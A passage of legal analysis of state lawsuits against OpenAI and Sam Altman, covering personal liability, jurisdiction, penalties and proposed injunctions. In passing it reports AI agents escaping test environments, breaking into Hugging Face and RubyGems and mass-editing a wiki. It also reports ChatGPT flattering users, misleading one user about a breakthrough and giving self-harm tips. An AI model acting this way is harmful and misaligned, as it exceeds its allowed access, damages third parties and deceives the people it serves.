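Florida was the first state to sue Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Private plaintiffs had already sued him, including Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It is still rare for a state to sue him, and Smalley calls Texas's attempt to hold Altman personally liable "an unusual move".

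California does not name Altman. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* lists the two organisations and "Does 1-100", placeholders that California plaintiffs use to add people or companies later, when they learn who else was responsible. Attorney General Bonta could therefore still add an executive if OpenAI's internal messages suggest that one was responsible.

Arizona appears to be suing only OpenAI. Its Attorney General announced a lawsuit against the company, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes all eight October suits as suits against OpenAI. The list of defendants on the complaint would be more conclusive than either source.

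### When is a chief executive personally liable?

Incorporation protects shareholders from a company's debts, but people are still liable for their own wrongdoing, even if they did it for their employer. For example, a delivery driver who runs someone over is liable along with the delivery company.

A state can apply the same idea to deception by showing that an executive personally took part in it. Some courts also accept proof that the executive knew about the deceptive practice and had the authority to control it.

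The leading Texas case is *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), in which a homebuilder's salesman misled buyers about the size of their lots. He argued that he had only been doing his job, but the Texas Supreme Court held that an employee is personally liable under the DTPA for misrepresentations he makes himself. The ruling helps Paxton with Altman's own public statements, but less with those of other people at OpenAI, because Paxton would probably have to show that Altman directed or approved them.

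A Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that a plaintiff can sue an individual under FDUTPA if that person was "a direct participant in the improper dealings". The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the person's company was a sham.

Florida can probably also argue that Altman is liable because he had authority to control the practices, since FDUTPA requires courts to give weight to how federal courts read the similar federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In *FTC v. Gem Merchandising* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers Florida upheld an order against a telemarketing company's president. It held that an individual is liable if he participated directly in the practices or had authority to control them, but that he has to pay only if he also had some knowledge of them.

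A chief executive nearly always has control, so under that test most of the argument would be about what Altman knew.

### What Altman allegedly did

Florida's complaint has 31 paragraphs under the heading "Sam Altman's Dangerous and Deceptive Management of OpenAI". Many of them come from a single April 2026 *New Yorker* article, whose reporters interviewed more than a hundred people. The paragraphs cover Altman's time at Loopt, his first company, where employees twice tried to remove him. They also cover his time at the startup investor Y Combinator, whose founder reportedly told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time", and the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him for not being candid with it and reinstated him four days later.

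Most of this does little to prove the case. Judges generally don't let a plaintiff use someone's past bad behavior to prove that he did wrong again. And if Altman lied to his own directors, he deceived them, not the people of Florida.

A handful of the allegations are much more relevant:

- In May 2024, safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o, and Altman "personally overruled them".
- In December 2022, he assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them.
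- In 2023, he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers considered a safety review of a new model unnecessary. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
- He pledged a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, and the team received 1 to 2%.
- He advertised GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates.

The most serious allegation is that Altman overruled the people responsible for safety and cut short the testing of GPT-4o. If that is true, he made the decision himself, which Florida can use in its negligence and product claims as well as under FDUTPA. It also supports the deception claim, because Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate, and an executive who had cut the testing short would have known this was untrue. But Florida cites no source for the allegation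 that he overruled staff, which closely follows one that Adam Raine's parents made in their own lawsuit, so it will need testimony from someone who was there.

The two stories about safety reviews are more useful as evidence of what Altman knew. If they are true, he knew that OpenAI sometimes skipped its own checks, and Florida needs to show such knowledge to hold him liable based on his control of the company.

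The pledge of computing power looks closer to ordinary consumer deception, because OpenAI announced it publicly. But a broken promise isn't necessarily a lie, so Florida would have to show that Altman never meant to keep it. The state would also have to explain why a customer choosing a chatbot would care how OpenAI divided up its chips.

Altman's remark about GPT-5 is the easiest to use under Texas's participation test because he made it himself, about a product OpenAI was selling. But he was boasting about how clever ChatGPT is, so the remark supports the claim that OpenAI exaggerated the chatbot's reliability and has little to do with suicide or children.

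Texas gives more prominence to a worse example, Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably end the world. That was a public warning, made seven years before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI's lawyers could fairly ask how someone who says such things is hiding the dangers of AI. Florida makes a similar mistake when it quotes him on the guns, gold and gas masks he keeps in case of disaster. Altman's belief that a future AI could attack humanity doesn't show he knew that ChatGPT's current parental controls don't work.

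### In charge, or involved?

On children's privacy and age checks, Florida alleges hardly anything specific about Altman. It says he has "personally chosen" which ChatGPT features go into production, but gives no example. It also says he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful behaviour. The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), from a private suit in federal court, contains nearly the same four verbs, which suggests they are lawyers' standard wording rather than the result of an investigation.

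In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed private plaintiffs' claims that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was personally liable for the harm social media did to children. Those claims used similarly general wording, and she held that control of a company's activities was not enough without specific facts about his own part in them. Her ruling doesn't bind a state court in Texas or Florida, but Altman's lawyers will certainly cite it.

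Texas has a further problem with its SCOPE Act claim against Altman. The Act puts its duties on a "digital service provider", which it defines partly as a person who owns or operates the service. Altman runs the OpenAI companies that operate ChatGPT, so a court would have to stretch the definition to treat him as the provider.

Florida brings nine of its ten counts against all the defendants but brings the fraud count only against OpenAI, even though it accuses Altman of dishonesty throughout the complaint. This is probably because the fraud count relies on OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and Florida doesn't allege that Altman wrote or approved that statement.

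The states' argument about what Altman knew is stronger for the period after this summer. The 15 state attorneys general addressed their August letter about the Hugging Face break-in to him by name, so after that he can't easily say he was unaware of their concerns about OpenAI's testing. But the letter came two months after Florida sued, and it was about experimental agents rather than ChatGPT's effects on its users.

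### Can a Texas or Florida court judge a Californian?

Altman lives in California. A court in another state must have personal jurisdiction over him before it can decide whether he broke the law. This means he must have enough connection with that state for it to be fair to make him defend himself there.

OpenAI's contacts with Texas and Florida don't automatically count as Altman's. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the US Supreme Court let a California actress sue two journalists in California over an article they had worked on in Florida. It held that being employees did not protect them from suit there, but that a court must look at each defendant's own contacts with the state. The journalists knew the article was about someone who lived and worked in California. Altman mostly addresses a worldwide audience, so Texas and Florida will find it harder to show that he aimed anything at them.

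Florida has an extra rule that could protect Altman. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman who had been sexually assaulted while working at a Florida 7-Eleven sued the chief executive of its parent company, who lived in Texas, for failing to provide proper security. The Florida Supreme Court held that Florida courts had no jurisdiction over him, because whatever he did about security, he did in Texas as an officer of the company. The court did not rule out jurisdiction in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct.

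Florida's negligence and product counts against Altman look a lot like the claim in *Doe v. Thompson*. The deception count has a better chance, because Florida alleges there that the defendants knew their statements were false. But Florida could invoke the exception for fraud more easily if it had included Altman in its fraud count.

Texas courts also separate an executive's own contacts with the state from his company's, though his job doesn't protect him if he personally deceived Texans. In September 2025 Altman went to Abilene, Texas, to show journalists a huge data centre being built for OpenAI. That trip probably doesn't help Paxton, because the claims have to arise from Altman's contacts with Texas, and the lawsuit isn't about the data centre.

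New Mexico ran into this problem when its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in December 2023. Torrez alleged that they had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram and had misled the public about it. In May 2024 the judge dismissed Zuckerberg from the case for lack of personal jurisdiction but let the case against Meta continue. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million.

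### What naming Altman changes in practice

Courts in Texas and Florida usually make it difficult to question a top executive under oath if other witnesses can provide the same information. An executive who is himself a defendant has much less protection. He may also have to hand over his own messages, including those on a personal phone, which OpenAI might say it doesn't control. Florida relies on the memory of Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, for what Altman told her during his brief removal in 2023. Written messages would be better evidence, and any from the days before GPT-4o's launch could settle whether he overruled the safety staff.

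The financial threat to Altman is probably smaller than it seems, because large companies generally pay their executives' legal costs and insure them against lawsuits. Delaware, where the OpenAI companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith. But insurance often doesn't cover civil penalties, and policies usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has found it.

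Suing Altman personally could make a settlement more or less likely. A state can offer to drop him from the case if OpenAI agrees to change ChatGPT, and he might want to avoid a public finding that he deceived people. He might also refuse to settle because his own reputation is at stake. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that Florida sued weeks before OpenAI's planned stock-market launch. That timing adds to the pressure, because investors are likely to care about a lawsuit that accuses the chief executive of dishonesty. An order against Altman personally could also apply to him at another company, whereas an order against OpenAI would affect him only while he worked there.

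All this raises the suspicion that the states named Altman partly for leverage or publicity. Klibanoff reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Altman's, backed Paxton's Senate campaign, which adds a political reason for suspicion in Texas. The allegations could still be true, but these possible motives are a reason to look for specific acts by Altman and give little weight to the general denunciations.

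A state also does not have to sue a chief executive to get his testimony. In New Mexico, nearly two years after the judge had removed Zuckerberg from the case, jurors watched a recording of him answering questions under oath.

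## What do the states ask the courts to order?

All four states ask for civil penalties and an injunction. The penalties could come to a few hundred thousand dollars or to billions, depending on how a court counts violations. The injunctions they seek also vary widely. Florida wants OpenAI to get parents' consent before it collects data from children under 13, while Texas wants to bar OpenAI from offering new models to Texans until an outside party approves them.

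### Penalties, damages and fees

The four states' statutes set maximum penalties, and a court can always award less.

| State | Maximum penalty per violation | Higher sum for some victims | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $10,000 | An additional amount, up to $250,000, if the conduct was calculated to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over | Asks for disgorgement and legal fees |
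| Florida | $10,000, for wilful violations | $15,000 if the victim is 60 or over, disabled, or in a military family | Asks for damages, restitution, disgorgement, legal fees and investigation costs |
| Arizona | $10,000, for wilful violations | None in the general penalty section | Statute allows restitution and disgorgement |
| California | $2,500, from each defendant | Up to $2,500 more if the victim is 65 or over, or disabled | Asks for disgorgement |

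Apart from Florida's provision for military families, none of the statutes sets a higher penalty for deceiving a child, even though three of the four suits are largely about children. Florida's list of requests cites only the section on the ordinary $10,000 penalty, so the Florida Attorney General may not plan to prove how many of the affected users were over 60.

The pleadings also contain two dollar figures that are there for procedural reasons and aren't estimates. Texas seeks "over $1,000,000", the highest of several brackets that plaintiffs can choose from under Texas court rules. Florida's figure of more than $50,000 is the threshold for suing in a circuit court.

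Florida makes the most ambitious claim for damages. It wants treble damages (three times the loss) but doesn't name a law that would allow them, and FDUTPA provides only for actual damages. It also wants punitive damages. Florida law doesn't let a plaintiff claim those until it has shown the judge some evidence for them, so in several counts Florida only reserves the right to claim them. It still asks for them in the list of requests at the end, and OpenAI can ask the judge to strike that request.

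Disgorgement, an order to give up money gained through unlawful conduct, could in theory cost OpenAI more than the penalties. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas wants disgorgement of the defendants' "assets", which can't mean everything they own. A court would need to know how much OpenAI earned because of the deception. Someone in Dallas who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT may have subscribed after reading that it was safe, or may have wanted help with spreadsheets and never thought about safety. The calculation is even harder in California's case, because OpenAI didn't sell anything to the organisations its agents broke into.

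### What counts as one violation?

Suppose Texas proves that OpenAI made 50 misleading statements. If each statement counts as one violation, at $10,000 each, the most Texas could win is $500,000. If each Texan who used ChatGPT counts as a separate violation, and there are a million of them, the maximum is $10 billion.

The DTPA doesn't specify which way to count violations. California's courts have addressed the question more often than most. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations by customer, so a salesman who told one household several lies had committed one violation.

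A more recent California case shows how large the number of violations can become when a company communicates with the public mainly through documents and websites. In 2020 a San Diego judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled patients and doctors about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted 275,195 violations of two statutes, based on how many times the company had circulated a misleading message, such as a brochure. At $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, the penalty came to about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court removed the roughly $42 million that was for conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

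In 2012 a judge in Arkansas, one of the states that sued OpenAI in October, used both methods in a case against another Johnson & Johnson company over its marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. Under the state's deceptive practices law, he imposed $2,500 for each of 4,569 letters to doctors, or about $11.4 million. Under a Medicaid fraud law, he imposed $5,000 for each of 238,874 prescriptions, or about $1.2 billion. The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out both awards in 2014 for reasons unrelated to how he counted violations.

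New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta in March 2026 also depended on a large number of violations. The state's statute allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000.

The states will probably argue for something like the pelvic mesh method. As Bracewell and Syed warn, Texas could treat almost anything a company publishes as a potential DTPA violation, and many online posts have a record of how many people saw them. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits, including Arizona's, object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. Those ratings reached an especially large audience. A court that counted every download as a violation would reach an enormous number, although many of the people who downloaded the app were adults with no interest in its age rating.

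Counting each child as one violation would be more natural for the claims about children's data. If Florida proved violations involving 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Texas could also count each minor under the SCOPE Act, if the Act covers ChatGPT.

No court is likely to award anything near $10 billion. The Texas statute requires the jury or judge to consider how serious the violations were, what amount would deter more of them, and how the penalty would affect the defendant's finances. OpenAI could also invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

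California's penalties look modest by comparison, even on a generous count. At the $2,500 per violation that Headwaters Wire reports, the two defendants would owe $200,000 each, or $400,000 together, if each of the 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents is a violation. The combined total would be $3.5 million if each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as a violation instead, and $88 million if each of their 17,600 separate actions did.

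Bonta could also count other acts alleged in the complaint as violations. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports his allegation that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library for the programming language Ruby, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. At $5,000 per edit for the two defendants together, the DseWiki edits alone would add $85 million. But a court might well treat thousands of edits by one runaway program as a single business practice, and even the larger figures would be small for a company that Texas says is worth over $1.4 trillion.

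### What OpenAI would have to change

Texas asks for the most. Besides barring minors from ChatGPT and requiring outside approval of new models, it wants adequate age checks and limits on features that encourage compulsive use, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Smalley adds that Texas wants ChatGPT to stop giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and committing violence.

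OpenAI would struggle to obey that last request as an absolute rule, though hardly anyone would object to its aim. The company's updated model failed some of its own tests on conversations about suicide, and no developer can promise a perfect score, so OpenAI would breach the order almost immediately. A judge could instead order specific precautions, such as ending a conversation or alerting a parent when a user describes a plan, and require OpenAI to measure how often those precautions fail.

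Texas's court rules also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing, without referring the reader to another document. A ban on features that "encourage compulsive use" would have to name the features.

The Florida Attorney General's most detailed request concerns children under 13. Before OpenAI collects or processes their data, it would have to:

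- give written notice of what it collects, how it uses the data and whom it shares them with;
- obtain consent from a parent, by a method that can confirm the person is the parent;
- let parents review the data and refuse any further use or storage of them;
- stop making children disclose more than is reasonably necessary to use ChatGPT;
- keep reasonable procedures for protecting the data.

This list closely follows the federal rules under COPPA, which OpenAI must obey anyway if they apply to it. But with an injunction, Florida could return to the same judge if OpenAI broke the rules again, instead of filing a new lawsuit.

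Florida's requests might also lead to age verification, though its list doesn't include it. OpenAI can't ask the parents of under-13s for consent unless it knows who is under 13, and people can use ChatGPT without an account. To comply, OpenAI would have to check everyone's age or stop collecting data from anyone whose age it didn't know.

Florida doesn't ask for an order making OpenAI delete all the data it has already collected from young children. Instead, parents could have their child's data deleted by refusing to let the company keep it. Even then, it isn't clear what would happen to a model that had already learned from the child's conversations. Florida alleges that OpenAI by default uses conversations to improve ChatGPT. Erasing a stored chat does not remove what the model learned from it. The Federal Trade Commission addressed this problem in a 2022 settlement that required the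 company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy any algorithms built from data it had improperly collected from children.

Florida's request for "reasonable procedures" could be rejected as too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Florida threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order didn't say what the laboratory had to do, so nobody could tell whether it had complied. The ruling doesn't bind state judges, but Florida would be wise to replace the phrase with specific security measures.

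Florida's other main request is that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and start warning people about them. Such an order would fit a deception claim about as closely as any could, and OpenAI could comply cheaply. Florida also asks the court to end the alleged public nuisance, but doesn't say what else OpenAI would have to do.

Arizona and the states that sued with it want court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act lets a judge issue any order necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. Because the Act isn't limited to deception, Arizona can justify asking for changes to ChatGPT's design more easily than Texas can.

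California asks for an injunction and abatement of the nuisance, which in practice means changes to how OpenAI tests its models. To address each of the main failings the Attorney General alleges, an order might require OpenAI to cut test environments off from the internet, have people watch the tests as they run, and report every escape to the state within a few days. It could also forbid tests of hacking ability until the environment passes an inspection.

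OpenAI does much of its work in San Francisco, so a California order about testing could affect a model long before anyone used it. A Texas order would apply only when OpenAI was ready to release the model to Texans.

As part of abatement, Bonta could also ask for a fund like the one in the lead-paint case, to help schools or small organisations secure their computers. The Unfair Competition Law alone wouldn't provide for such a fund. It lets a court make a company return money it took from people, but not compensate RubyGems for the days its staff spent cleaning up.

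The extra penalties for disobeying an injunction might not hurt OpenAI much. Texas's statute allows $10,000 for each breach but caps the total at $50,000. Arizona's allows $25,000 per breach. Judges can also hold people who defy an order in contempt and jail them, so an order that named Sam Altman would be harder for OpenAI to treat as a business cost.

### An outside evaluator for every new model

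Texas makes the most unusual request in any of the suits. According to Bot Mutiny, its petition asks the court to bar OpenAI from releasing a new AI model to users in Texas until a court-approved independent evaluator has "reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release".

That wording leaves open who would choose the evaluator. Smalley describes a "court-appointed" expert, but approving someone isn't the same as appointing them. If the judge only approves a name, OpenAI could presumably propose a firm it already works with, hire it and pay its fees. If the judge appoints the expert, Texas's rules on court-appointed experts, called masters, would probably apply. The court would then set the fee and add it to the costs of the case, which the losing side usually pays. Texas judges can appoint a master only in exceptional cases and for good cause. In *Simpson v. Canales* (1991), the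 Texas Supreme Court enforced that limit against a judge in an ordinary injury case who had sent all the pre-trial disputes over evidence to a master.

Finding someone qualified would also be hard. The nonprofit METR has tested OpenAI's models before release, but it mainly studies whether a model could act dangerously on its own. Texas is worried about what ChatGPT tells a suicidal 15-year-old, and judging that takes psychiatrists and people who know how teenagers use chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute has tested this, but it has also urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, so OpenAI would surely object that it isn't independent.

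The larger gap is that the clause requires the evaluator to review the guardrails and approve the release but, as quoted, doesn't define how good the guardrails must be. It's unclear whether a model would pass if it handled 95% of conversations about self-harm well, or whether it must be safe in absolute terms or only safer than the model it replaces. One evaluator might approve a model that another would reject, and OpenAI couldn't know in advance what to build.

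OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and between such releases it can change a model without renaming it. If "new AI model" means only a model with a new name, the clause would miss some of the most important changes. For example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users was a revision of an existing model, so OpenAI could have released it in Texas without review.

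If the clause covers every revision, it would delay them all, including safety fixes. If OpenAI revised its model every week and each review took four weeks, the evaluator would always have about four reviews under way, and Texans would use a version that was a month old. Under such a clause, OpenAI might have needed permission to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, because going back to the older one would have been another revision.

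Texas could solve most of this with better drafting. An order could define which changes are large enough to need review, set a deadline for the evaluator, and let OpenAI make urgent safety fixes and explain them afterwards. It would also have to specify whether the clause covers businesses in Texas that build products on OpenAI's models.

### Has any court done something like this?

Courts have often appointed outsiders to monitor companies, including the software maker Microsoft. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three technical experts. Microsoft chose one, the government plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could examine the Windows source code. The committee checked whether Microsoft was complying with the settlement, but it couldn't block the release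 of a new version of Windows.

After a federal judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices, she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to monitor the company's compliance with antitrust law. Apple complained about his bill, about $138,000 for the first two weeks, and tried to have him removed. An appeals court let him stay, but it had earlier made clear that his job was to check whether Apple had proper compliance policies and training, not to investigate everything its executives did.

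Neither Bromwich nor the Microsoft committee could veto products. The best precedent for such a veto is in medicine. In 2012 the drug maker Ranbaxy agreed to a court order that kept drugs from several of its factories out of the United States until an outside expert had inspected the factories and federal regulators were satisfied. Texas's request looks much like this order, but Ranbaxy's expert could use detailed federal rules on how to make drugs, and the regulators had the final word. There are no comparable rules for chatbots, and Texas would let the evaluator decide alone.

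OpenAI could also cite an earlier episode in the Microsoft litigation. In 1997 the trial judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as a special master to work out the facts and propose legal conclusions about whether Microsoft had violated a previous settlement. An appeals court revoked the appointment the next year because the judge had handed over the central question in the case. In Texas's case, the central question is arguably whether a model is safe enough to sell.

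### Is the clause proportionate to a deception claim?

The usual remedy for a misleading statement is an order to stop making it, and sometimes to correct it. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the maker of Listerine to say in its advertising that the mouthwash would not help prevent colds. The order did not require anyone to approve later versions of Listerine. The equivalent for OpenAI would be an order to stop saying that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe, or to publish how often its safeguards fail.

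The text of the DTPA also favours OpenAI here. It lets the attorney general ask for an injunction against the unlawful "method, act, or practice", and releasing a model isn't in itself deceptive. If OpenAI released a model with a plain warning that it may give dangerous answers to people in distress, Texas would have little left to object to under its deception claim, but the evaluator clause would still block the release.

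Texas has a serious argument, though. It says that OpenAI misled people about safety, and ordinary customers can't check such a claim. If Altman did cut short the testing of GPT-4o, as Florida alleges, a judge would have reason to doubt OpenAI's next assurance too, and could reasonably want someone outside the company to check it first. Correcting an advertisement would also do little to protect a 13-year-old who never reads the correction.

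A court's order may reach somewhat further than the original wrong. In *San Antonio Bar Association v. Guardian Abstract* (1956), the Texas Supreme Court held that an injunction should be broad enough to prevent a defendant from doing the same thing in a slightly different form. The court also said that an injunction must not stop a defendant from doing what it has a right to do. OpenAI has a right to sell a product it describes honestly.

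The evaluator clause also raises the question of who should make such a rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) calls Paxton's approach "regulation through enforcement" and lists DTPA suits against Netflix, Meta, WhatsApp and Discord within a few days in May. The clause is an extreme example of that approach. It would set up a licensing system for AI models in Texas that the legislature has never voted for, and it would cover only OpenAI, so competitors could keep releasing models to Texans without approval. Texas's own 2025 AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, banned certain intentional misuses and did not require approval before a release.

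The clause, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is probably too broad. A court that found OpenAI liable could get most of the benefit by barring the company from advertising a new model as safe for teenagers until an outside evaluator had tested that claim and published the results. This narrower order would address deception, so OpenAI could still release the model without making the claim, and parents would learn something from the omission.

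### Barring minors from ChatGPT

Texas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to anyone under 18 in the state. The evidence for this ban is better than the evidence for the evaluator clause, because the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests showed that alerts to parents can fail. OpenAI can't easily argue that a ban is impracticable, because Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

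A 2024 deception case offers a precedent for banning minors. The Federal Trade Commission and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app, of falsely claiming that AI filtered out bullying. NGL agreed in a settlement to stop offering the app to under-18s, so no judge had to decide whether the ban went too far. NGL also had a much narrower use than ChatGPT. A 17-year-old may use ChatGPT for chemistry homework and to talk about feeling worthless, and a similar ban on ChatGPT would end both uses.

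Paxton's request to ban minors from ChatGPT sits awkwardly with Texas's SCOPE Act, which is based on the assumption that minors will use the services it covers and gives their parents tools to supervise them. If the Act applies to ChatGPT, the legislature has already chosen supervision for this kind of service, and Paxton is asking a judge to choose prohibition instead. The request for a ban also overlaps oddly with the request for parental tools, because parents wouldn't need tools to manage their children's accounts if children weren't allowed to have accounts.

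A ban might leave some teenagers worse off. Those who got around it by posing as adults would lose the stricter settings and parental alerts that OpenAI has built for younger users, however poor these are now. Others would move to a rival chatbot that the order doesn't cover. To catch teenagers who lie about their age, OpenAI would have to check adults' ages too, perhaps by asking millions of Texans for identity documents. That would give the company even more personal data, and the case is partly about how much it already collects. OpenAI would also argue that the ban violates the free-speech rights of young people who want to use ChatGPT.

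Texas could use its request for a temporary injunction to try to bar minors from ChatGPT before any trial. But the main purpose of a temporary injunction in Texas is to preserve the existing situation until the court can decide the case, and teenagers already use ChatGPT. A judge who was worried about them in the meantime could order a smaller measure, such as working alerts to parents, and have an expert test whether the alerts arrive.

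## What defences does OpenAI have, and what have the courts done so far?

As of 6 December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether OpenAI broke any of the laws that Texas, Florida, Arizona and California rely on. The only reported ruling in the four cases was in Florida's favour, on which court should hear its case. But OpenAI has already tried several defences against private plaintiffs, so the states have a fair idea of which defences to expect.

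### Where each case stands

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, a month after the state filed it. On 10 July Florida asked for the case to be sent back and called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The federal judge, Aileen Cannon, returned the case to state court in September, about ten weeks after OpenAI moved it, as Dickerson reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

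On 28 September Florida asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Part of the request repeats the complaint, such as requiring parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. But *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Texas asked for something very similar less than four weeks later. Florida's request about new models is broader because it covers their development, whereas Texas's covers only their release to Texans. If the court agreed, a judge in a rural Florida county would supervise work that OpenAI does largely in San Francisco.

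Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to how it prolongs conversations. As evidence, the state cites the attack on RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after Florida sued. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Florida argues that OpenAI's own leaders have called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is a weak legal argument, since a company can want rules for its whole industry and still oppose an order that binds only that company.

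To grant the injunction, the judge would have to find that Florida is likely to win, so the motion could produce the first ruling on OpenAI's defences in a state's case. No hearing or decision on the motion is known. In November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as the latest event, but that timeline also omits the case's time in federal court, so it isn't strong evidence that nothing else happened.

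No hearing or ruling is known in Texas or Arizona. California gives a defendant 30 days from formal delivery of the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first response there is due in mid-December at the earliest.

OpenAI might begin its Texas defence as Netflix did when Ken Paxton sued Netflix under the same consumer protection statute in the same county. Netflix asked the court to throw out the case because the executives who made the decisions work in California, according to the newsletter Next TMT. Texas requires a defendant to raise that objection before almost anything else, or lose the right to raise it. OpenAI's paying customers in Texas weaken the objection, but Google won a similar argument there in 2025.

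### Why a state's own suit is hard to move to federal court

A defendant can move a case to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Companies can often move private suits because federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states. A state doesn't count as a citizen of any state, so OpenAI can't move these suits on that ground. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the US Supreme Court also ruled that companies couldn't move a state's consumer case to federal court as a mass action, a type of large group lawsuit, even though Mississippi was seeking money for its residents.

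That leaves cases that arise under federal law. Judges decide whether a case does by looking only at the plaintiff's claims, so although OpenAI may have good federal defences, it generally has to raise them in state court. Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025) describes a case in which New York's attorney general sued Allstate companies over a data breach. The companies argued that a federal privacy law overrode the state's claims. The federal judge sent the case back to state court, partly because that argument was a defence.

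OpenAI based its argument for federal jurisdiction on Florida's fourth count, which relies on the federal children's privacy law, COPPA. Under *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), a state-law claim can belong in federal court if it necessarily raises a federal question that the parties dispute and that matters to the federal system as a whole, and if federal courts can take such cases without upsetting the balance between them and the state courts. OpenAI argued that COPPA's application to "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question.

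Florida replied that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims and that it sought nothing under COPPA itself, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). It also asked for its legal costs, arguing that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for moving the case to federal court. Precedent favoured Florida. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug maker in state court, partly for breaking federal labelling law, and the Supreme Court held that this did not make it a federal case.

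Cannon ruled that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply, according to the Mealey's report *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which a federal law governs a subject so thoroughly that courts treat a state-law claim about it as a federal one. Courts have applied it to some disputes over employee benefits.

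Florida had good reason to say it was making no federal claim. COPPA lets state attorneys general enforce it directly, but only in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that when Florida brought a COPPA claim against Meta in a federal court in Florida, a judge ruled that the court couldn't hear it, because COPPA cases generally have to be brought where the defendant is. By suing OpenAI under state law, Florida can make much the same accusation in Highlands County.

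Federal law generally doesn't allow appeals from this kind of ruling, so OpenAI probably can't overturn it. The ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but OpenAI would find it even harder to move Texas's case to federal court, because both of Texas's claims rely on Texas statutes. OpenAI might be able to move California's case if Rob Bonta uses a federal computer-crime law to show that OpenAI's testing was an *unlawful* business practice. He could avoid that risk by citing California's own computer-crime law instead.

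Calvert (2026) wrote in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, a week before reports of the ruling, that Florida's suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model for suing chatbot companies. The ruling makes that model more attractive, because a state that follows it has a good chance of keeping its case in its own courts.

### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

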